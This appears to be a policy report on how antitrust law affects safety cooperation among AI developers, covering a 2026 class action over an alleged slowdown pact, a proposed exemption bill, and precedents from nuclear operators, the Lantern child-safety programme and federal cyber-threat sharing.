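A pact to slow AI development would limit how fast products improve, rather than how many the companies sell. The harm could be similar, since a developer that knows its rivals will not overtake it can charge the same for an older model. But judges automatically condemn only the kinds of agreement they know well, and have little experience with competitors slowing research for safety reasons. So they might apply the rule of reason or a shortened version of it.

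Developers could not easily defend an agreement by arguing that competition makes AI too dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers can defend a joint test much more easily by showing that it improves their products than by claiming a benefit from competing less.

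### From sharing a jailbreak to delaying a launch

The table ranks four kinds of cooperation by their likely risk under American law. The details of an arrangement could move it up or down.

| Activity | Likely risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging a vulnerability | Low | Adding news about prices, customers or launch dates |
| Testing each other's models | Fairly low | Testing unreleased models, or promising not to advertise the results |
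| Setting a common safety standard | Moderate | Writing the standard so that it shuts out smaller competitors |
| Agreeing to delay a release or slow development | High | Acting without any legal authority from the government |

When a developer tells a rival about a jailbreak, the rival can still choose when to fix its own model and compete as hard as before. Cross-testing reveals more, but the 2025 pilot probably helped customers, who could read about weaknesses in both companies' models. The draft contract excluded unreleased models, which would also have reduced the antitrust risk by keeping launch plans out of the tests.

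Standards are harder to judge because a good safety rule may also exclude somebody's product. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. The founders of the planned standards body could reduce the risk of unfairly excluding products by giving smaller developers and makers of open models a real vote.

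In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using their arrangement for sharing pollution-control technology to hold that technology back. It alleged, among other things, that they had agreed to install devices only on a common date. The carmakers settled without a trial. An arrangement to share safety research can therefore lead to an antitrust case if companies use it to decide when any of them may apply the research.

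### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The four are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and three times their losses, the standard award for private plaintiffs in antitrust cases.

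They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It relies on a series of statements:

- In July, leading developers signed a statement that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination from then.
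- On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, which the plaintiffs treat as an offer.
- Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
- On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.
- On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

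Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and Altman's remark as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They object to competitors arranging a slowdown privately. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

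Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts generally protect such lobbying, even when competitors do it together. The four companies could therefore campaign for a law that slowed them all down, although they might not be free to agree to the same slowdown themselves.

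### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Their best evidence may be the sequence of public statements, since each executive knew what the others had said. But an executive can praise an essay without promising to follow it. "We should all go slower" also doesn't specify how much slower, for how long or on which models, and the plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found messages that settled those details. The companies might point out that Lehane was describing work on safety, which doesn't require anybody to slow down.

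The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. This would be much easier if the judge treated the agreement as a limit on output. Under the rule of reason, they would need to define a market and show that the companies' models improved more slowly than they would have without the agreement. It would be hard to separate the agreement's effects from those of a company's own safety problems.

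Finally, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money. Huamani reports their argument that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable to consumers. Suppose ten million people paid $20 a month for a year, and a jury found the service was worth 5% less because of the agreement. Each subscriber would have lost $1 a month, for a total of $120 million. Tripling this gives $360 million. In antitrust cases, plaintiffs can collect the whole amount from any one defendant, and that defendant cannot make the others contribute. A company that joined in with a single social media post could therefore have to pay all of it if the jury counted the post as an acceptance.

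The first arguments were over SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed the attempt on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. As of early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on whether the companies made the alleged agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

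### Does safety cooperation need a waiver?

Amodei and Lehane appeared to disagree about whether developers need an antitrust exemption, a rule that shields specified cooperation between competitors from competition law. Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them with a waiver. Three days later, Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety. According to Claims Journal, he cited the airline industry as a precedent for this kind of cooperation.

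Much of the disagreement arises because Amodei and Lehane were discussing different activities. Amodei proposed in his essay that developers coordinate how quickly they improve their models, which is the riskiest activity in the table. Lehane was talking about work already under way, which included common standards. Both could be right, because companies can usually compare safety tests without a waiver but would take a serious risk by agreeing on a launch date.

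However, Altman made his remark about not waiting for an exemption in reply to an essay about pace. He said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence", which most naturally refers to safety requirements but is vague enough for the plaintiffs to read it differently. Companies that discuss standards and pace in the same series of meetings may struggle to show later which subject a promise concerned.

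Legal strategy may also explain the difference. Asking for a waiver suggests that a company's plans might be illegal without one, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* are already using Amodei's request in this way. OpenAI therefore had a reason to say it needed no waiver, whether or not its lawyers were confident.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term in the headline, "moat-digging", implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

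### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption two months before Amodei's essay. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and distillation, but the bill's text goes considerably further. The version they offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), among the amendments of 13 July.

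The amendment has two parts. One would let companies exchange information or help each other in good faith to deal with certain AI security risks. The other would let them coordinate a delay or limit on the development, training or release of AI, provided that they first told the Attorney General in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict. They would not have to wait for approval. The risks are that an AI system could:

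- substantially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- improve itself, or help to improve other AI, in a way that could lead to any of these dangers
- fall into the hands of China or another listed country and threaten national security
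- be open to unauthorised access, including distillation, that creates one of the first four dangers or benefits a listed country

The list would cover most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members share. It would probably not cover all of a trial like the one in 2025, because OpenAI also tested how often models invent facts about people. The amendment requires the exchange to have an "exclusive purpose" and allows only an insubstantial part of it to serve any other purpose. Companies that wanted the amendment's protection might have to drop such tests or run them separately. They would also need internal controls to prevent what they learned from being used for anything else, such as product development.

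The exemption would work as an affirmative defence. Customers could still sue, and the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. It would therefore help them win a lawsuit but might not spare them the expense of one. The plaintiffs in *Buist* allege that the defendants agreed to slow down in an exchange of public statements. If they did, the exemption would not have protected them unless they had notified the Attorney General beforehand.

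The part on exchanging information expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but those exclusions do not extend to the part on joint delays. Notices to the Attorney General would also stay confidential, so a small developer might never learn that its largest competitors had agreed to a delay, or why. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* explains that, under the separate bill, courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made AI security risks worse, and Representative Whitesides's office says the Attorney General could ask them to do so.

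The proposal has not become law. On 14 July, the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill, mostly because Democrats objected to its funding level and to military action involving Iran. Banks and Schiff introduced their separate bill on 23 July, with a companion in the House. Representative Bob Latta offered a similar amendment to the House's defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

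Press accounts of the proposal's progress differ. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the legislation had become part of the defence bill, according to Claims Journal. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, although the headline uses only the word "sought". According to the official record, the Senate received the amendment in July and set it aside without a vote. The press reports may refer to an informal deal to include it later.

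Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption is not in that bill, its sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when a new Congress meets and unfinished bills lapse. The Democrats, Schiff's party, will then control both chambers, but they have also promised closer oversight of AI companies.

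### Legal routes that already exist

Developers can reduce their legal risk without a new law. A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department issued a favourable letter to CyberPoint, which planned to run a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. But these letters do not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so one would not have prevented a suit like *Buist*. The department also normally publishes them, which may discourage companies that want to keep their talks quiet.

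The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers better protection against private plaintiffs. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than three times that amount. In the subscription example, the plaintiff would recover $120 million instead of $360 million.

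Cross-testing might qualify, because the Act covers testing and the exchange of research information. A promise to delay a launch would be much harder to describe as research. The Act also protects organisations that write standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and include a way to appeal. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so the founders of a body like SAFA would still face their own risk.

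The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust liability. Two developers could use it to share the internet addresses of hackers trying to steal a model. Its coverage of other AI risks is less clear. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus is not obviously a cyber threat. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which might leave out some distillation. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues that sharing information about AI threats has no equivalent protection.

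Congress has extended the 2015 Act, and with it the existing protection, only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House's defence bill would renew the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision in the final version. If the Act expired, companies would lose their explicit exemption, though exchanging threat information would not automatically become illegal.

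Informal encouragement from the government is no substitute for any of these. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on safety standards among themselves, but that request alone would not protect them if a court found the standards anticompetitive.

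### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. Companies can defend an arrangement by showing that it brings technical or economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

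In 2021, the European Commission applied these rules to talks between Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group about systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission found that the carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total, and spared Daimler because Daimler had revealed the cartel. It had no concerns about some of the other things the carmakers had discussed, such as a common design for the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. AI developers could similarly agree on a format for reporting jailbreaks, but they would take a large risk by agreeing not to exceed a minimum level of safety.

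### Has legal doubt stopped anyone?

Just Security argues that uncertainty about antitrust law deters useful collaboration on AI security. The best evidence is the Forum's exchange of information on distillation. Legal doubts limited that exchange but did not stop it, according to Bloomberg's sources. No public account appears to identify a specific warning or test that a developer abandoned because of antitrust law.

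Several cases suggest that uncertainty about antitrust law is not a major obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and the Forum's members signed their agreement the same year. Companies that were slow to disclose break-ins in 2026 gave other reasons for the delay. No reporting attributes the apparent failure of the cross-testing contract to antitrust law. Lawyers may still have stopped exchanges that nobody outside the companies heard about.

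A developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for holding back can address that concern by asking for a business review letter or registering a joint research project. If it does neither, outsiders have some reason to suspect that it is more worried about its trade secrets or its reputation. But these steps take time and attract publicity, so a company with sincere legal concerns might still decline them, especially if it only wants to send a rival one warning.

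Legal doubt is a much better reason to avoid an agreement on pace. The plaintiffs in *Buist* sued six days after Amodei published his essay, and they built their case almost entirely on executives' public statements. Other executives may decide to discuss such matters privately or only with the government. Private talks would be harder for customers and smaller competitors to challenge, and the companies would still face the same law if a court later ordered them to hand over their emails.

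## How nuclear operators, online platforms and cyber defenders began sharing

Companies in other industries have shared sensitive safety information for years. American nuclear operators have inspected each other's plants since the early 1980s. Online platforms exchange warnings about child abusers through the Lantern programme, which began as a pilot. The US government also offered organisations a free channel and legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats, but very few contributed anything in the early years.

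### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in much the same way 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer saw the danger and wanted to send operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

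The electricity companies organised quickly after the accident. In April they formed a committee of eight senior executives, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and share lessons among them.

Accounts differ on how voluntarily the nuclear industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal (2010) reports that the industry acted on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* dates INPO's incorporation to before the panel's final report. The companies probably began planning it on their own, knowing that investigators might soon propose something stricter.

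Nuclear operators also had money at stake. The Three Mile Island cleanup took 14 years and cost more than $1 billion, according to Marsh's *5 Lessons from the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, and the industry soon realised that an accident at any plant would hurt every operator. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), who was a senior executive at a company that ran reactors, counts 100 new plants cancelled after the accident.

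Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other large reactors must help pay. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the government's nuclear regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" that made the companies each other's insurers.

A simplified example shows how pooling accident costs can give an operator a financial reason to share what it learns. Suppose ten operators each face a 1% chance per year of an accident that causes $1 billion of damage, and one of them learns something that would halve the risk at the other nine. Sharing the lesson would save those nine a combined $45 million a year on average. If each operator pays for its own accidents, the one that shares saves nothing. If all ten split the cost of every accident equally, it saves an average of $4.5 million a year.

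But pooling also reduces what an operator pays for being careless. Its own accidents now cost it an average of $1 million a year instead of $10 million, because the other operators pay the rest. The others therefore have good reason to check how it runs its plant.

### Private grades with a regulator behind them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years to watch the operators at work and look for weaknesses. The team includes experienced staff from other companies. INPO reports to the plant's owner in confidence and grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face colleagues who might have to help pay for an accident there.

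Insurers add to the pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Devanney argues that membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned early in 1988. INPO's criticism carried much more weight once the regulator had closed the plant.

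A 1998 MIT study, described in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, modelled INPO's effects and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Companies valued this for commercial reasons too, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience.

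### Why INPO is hard to copy

In 1979, most American electricity companies were local monopolies. A company in Georgia could tell one in Ohio how to prevent a plant shutdown without losing customers to it. AI developers sell similar products to the same people, so a rival can profit from what they share. INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition, but by then it was well over a decade old and companies had come to rely on it.

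AI developers also lack the common fund. A serious accident at one might lead to stricter rules for all of them, but no law requires Google to compensate people harmed by Anthropic. The government's order on Fable 5 forced only Anthropic to take a model offline. Competitors may even gain customers from such an event, as long as the public doesn't blame the whole industry.

The oil industry considered INPO as a model in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. SAFA's founders plan to start without government oversight, so they would copy INPO's private inspections without the regulator that gave those inspections much of their force.

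New companies may not want to join even a successful scheme. E&E News reports that some developers of new reactors doubt they need so much cooperation through INPO, and a heading in the article quotes the objection that "it is too early". These companies were not operating reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and some have no plant to inspect yet.

### Lantern's two-year trial

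People who abuse children online often use several services. They may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and sell images through a payment service, so each company sees only part of the abuse. Platforms could already check uploads against shared lists of hashes (digital fingerprints of known abuse images), but a hash does not show that the owner of a banned gaming account is also using a social network.

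The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, built Lantern to connect such evidence. Its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* dates the official launch to August 2023, after a two-year pilot. During the pilot, Meta used information from the file-sharing company MEGA to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The figure is Meta's own, but it gave other companies a concrete reason to join, and only a trial with real data could have produced it.

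A company that finds abuse on its own service removes it and can then send other companies a signal, such as a web address, a hash or an account name. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how Meta shared signals about a man who was apparently producing and distributing images of abuse. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to identify 18 connected accounts that it suspected of buying or selling such images. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been hard to recognise as abuse without the signals.

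Before the launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess the risks to human rights. BSR's main concerns included wrongful bans. If one platform misjudges a user and passes on the name, several others may ban the same person. A signal also loses some context each time somebody forwards it.

The rules of the programme address this in several ways:

- A company must apply, show that it has staff who can investigate signals by hand, and sign a legal agreement with the other participants.
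- Somebody must review each signal before uploading it, and attach at least one label from a common list.
- The recipient must carry out its own investigation and act only if it finds a violation of its own rules.
- Participants may not accept contributions to the database from governments, and they must disclose any government request for access within 14 days.

In 2025, the Tech Coalition added a stricter procedure for cases in which the suspected abuser is also a child. It helps the company that found the case share the information directly with the platform concerned rather than with all members. AI developers could treat working jailbreaks similarly, telling everyone that an attack exists but sending the exact text only to companies whose models it affects.

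Lantern ran a second pilot, with financial companies. In 2025 the Tech Coalition made their participation a permanent part of the programme, and three had joined by the end of the year. BSR reviewed this expansion separately, because losing a bank account can harm an innocent person more than losing a social media profile.

### What Lantern's figures measure

By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled. The number that shared signals during the year rose from 8 to 15, and the number that reported what they did with signals rose from 9 to 21. Eight companies, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, were not yet contributing regularly. The Tech Coalition accepts that new members need time to prepare.

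The table shows how many accounts, files and web addresses companies acted against because of a signal. It excludes action by the company that sent the signal. The 2023 figures are the Tech Coalition's three-year totals minus the figures for the later years.

| Action against | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Images, videos and other content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
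| Web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |

Action against accounts fell by 69% in 2025, although more companies contributed and they shared many more signals. The type of signal may partly explain the drop. Of the 983,602 signals shared that year, only 6,941 contained account information, and the Tech Coalition acknowledges that this category had declined. It also wants companies to send more recent information, since a recipient may already have dealt with an old case.

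Changes in record-keeping could also have affected the results. Reporting outcomes is voluntary, and the 2025 figures cover 26 companies, so the Tech Coalition calls its totals a minimum. The figures are still far more useful than a count of signals alone. If the Frontier Model Forum published how many model weaknesses its members had fixed because of a warning, outsiders could judge its exchange similarly without learning what the weaknesses were.

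Lantern deals with an easier subject than most AI safety work. Hardly anyone defends the sexual abuse of children, and no platform wants to compete by tolerating it. A signal usually concerns an offender rather than a fault in the sender's product, and the recipient can check it fairly easily by opening a link or examining an account. Sharing the addresses of people who attack AI models would be much the same, but developers can disagree for weeks about whether a new ability is dangerous.

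The companies also had to accept the unusual arrangement of storing Lantern's data on ThreatExchange, a system that Meta developed and provides for free. Using it probably saved the Tech Coalition a lot of time and money. AI developers have more need of a neutral host, because OpenAI, for example, would be less likely to store descriptions of its models' weaknesses on Google's system.

BSR warned that laws might pressure companies to act on every signal they receive through Lantern, which could discourage some from participating fully. A developer that receives a written warning about its model has a similar worry.

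### A free channel that few companies used

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened its Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system in March 2016. Members send and receive cyber threat indicators, such as the internet address of an attacker's computer or the sender's address on a fraudulent email. Software can read these indicators and use them to block an attack almost immediately. The system is free, and it removes contributors' names before sharing their information.

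Banks and several other industries had run their own centres for sharing cyber threat information since around 2000. GAO, Congress's audit office, therefore seems to overstate the case when it writes that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share this information before AIS. AIS did offer a faster channel open to every industry, and the 2015 law behind it protected companies from liability if they followed the official procedures.

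Hundreds of organisations eventually joined AIS, but nearly all of them received indicators without sharing any. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The figures below come from the same office's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). CISA is the DHS cybersecurity agency that runs AIS.

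| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Individual contributors account for the largest swings in the last column. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. In the inspector general's report on that period, CISA partly blamed the collapse on the agency's withdrawal over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

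The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile because it depended largely on one private cybersecurity platform. The platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all members and 83% in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million, though still higher than in 2023. These totals also overstate the number of distinct indicators, because the same indicator can appear in both collections.

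Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, so each indicator cost roughly $11 in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024. One new member accounted for almost all of the drop, and the lower figure does not show whether the indicators stopped any attacks. An official could still present it as a huge gain in efficiency.

### Why organisations left or kept quiet

Much of the information was hard to use. In the 2020 report, 11 of the 17 participants who gave the inspector general feedback said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. An internet address on its own does not show who used it, how recently or against whom. A company that blocks an address belonging to a customer harms its own business.

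CISA gave AIS little support. In 2017 and 2018, no employee worked on it full time, and the share of her time that its manager spent on it fell from 50% to 20%. Participants complained of incompatible file formats and wanted training on how to contribute. When membership fell after 2020, the inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would share data, according to The Record.

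Remaining non-federal participants told the inspector general's office in the 2025 review that AIS was useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 participants the office contacted gave feedback, and they may have been the most enthusiastic. Officials reported that some federal bodies did not want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, or thought they had nothing new to offer.

Legal risk cannot explain the fall in membership, because the 2015 law was in force throughout. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law first lapsed in late 2025 and lapsed again in early 2026. The rules were not obviously at fault either. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found the agencies' policies and procedures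 sufficient for 2023 and 2024, when AIS had fewer members than in any year since 2016.

AIS had legal protection and a working channel for years, but few members found it worthwhile to contribute. Some companies may still need that protection. Business associations say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, depends on the same law.

AIS is only loosely comparable to sharing among AI developers. It handles millions of small technical details for organisations that mostly do not know each other, whereas the Forum's six members might exchange only a few important warnings in a month. A developer that never contributed would be easier to notice in a group that small. AIS hides contributors' names, which makes non-contributors harder to notice. Anonymity protects a company that has been attacked, but also denies it credit for helping.

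### When a company gains by taking without giving

Suppose a company gains $200,000 a year from receiving threat information, and preparing its own information for others would cost $50,000. Its contribution would be worth $1,000 to each of 250 other members, or $250,000 in total. But the company comes out $200,000 ahead if it only receives, and $150,000 ahead if it also contributes. If every member makes the same calculation and only receives, which economists call free riding, there is nothing to receive.

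In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled sharing between two firms. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and sharing lets it benefit from part of what the other has learned. Each then spends less, but both can still end up safer, and each can reach its old level of security at a lower cost.

For example, two firms that each spend $10 million alone might each spend $7 million when they share. If each can use half of the other's work, each has the equivalent of $10.5 million of protection. But if one firm stops sharing while the other continues, it keeps its $10.5 million of protection and leaves its partner with $7 million. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that without a further incentive, each firm will try to do this, and together the firms will spend too little on security.

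Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modelled two competitors that choose their prices, their security spending and how much security information to share. In the model, better security makes customers more willing to buy, and sharing and spending reinforce each other. Firms gain more from sharing when they are larger and when their products are close substitutes.

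This would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which are large and sell similar products. However, the result depends on customers responding to better security. A bank may choose an AI model partly because it resists attacks, but most people who use a chatbot to write emails probably never ask about security. If few customers care, a developer gets little of the benefit and still gives its competitor free help.

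The two models also differ on whether sharing leads companies to do less of their own work. A developer that regularly received jailbreaks from five competitors might employ fewer testers, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn would expect. If all six did this, they would have fewer discoveries to share. The Forum could watch for this by asking members how many serious flaws their own staff find each year.

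One remedy for free riding is to give information only to members that contribute. In the example above, a company facing this rule would contribute, because $150,000 is better than nothing. But a small company may have nothing new to offer, and shutting it out leaves its customers less safe.

Lantern's rule is less strict. It expects members to contribute regularly, but they can do so by commenting on the quality of other companies' signals or reporting how they used them. A company that discovers little itself can still help others learn which information is useful. Almost half of Lantern's members shared signals in 2025, compared with under 4% of AIS participants in 2018. Lantern is much smaller and chooses its members carefully, so the rule may explain only part of the difference.

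AI developers could not credibly threaten to withhold every kind of information. If Microsoft discovered a jailbreak that helped people make biological weapons, it would want Meta to fix the flaw even if Meta had never shared anything. Microsoft could more easily withhold its test collections or details of how its filters work. A developer that shared nothing would still receive urgent warnings, but would have to build more of its own defences.
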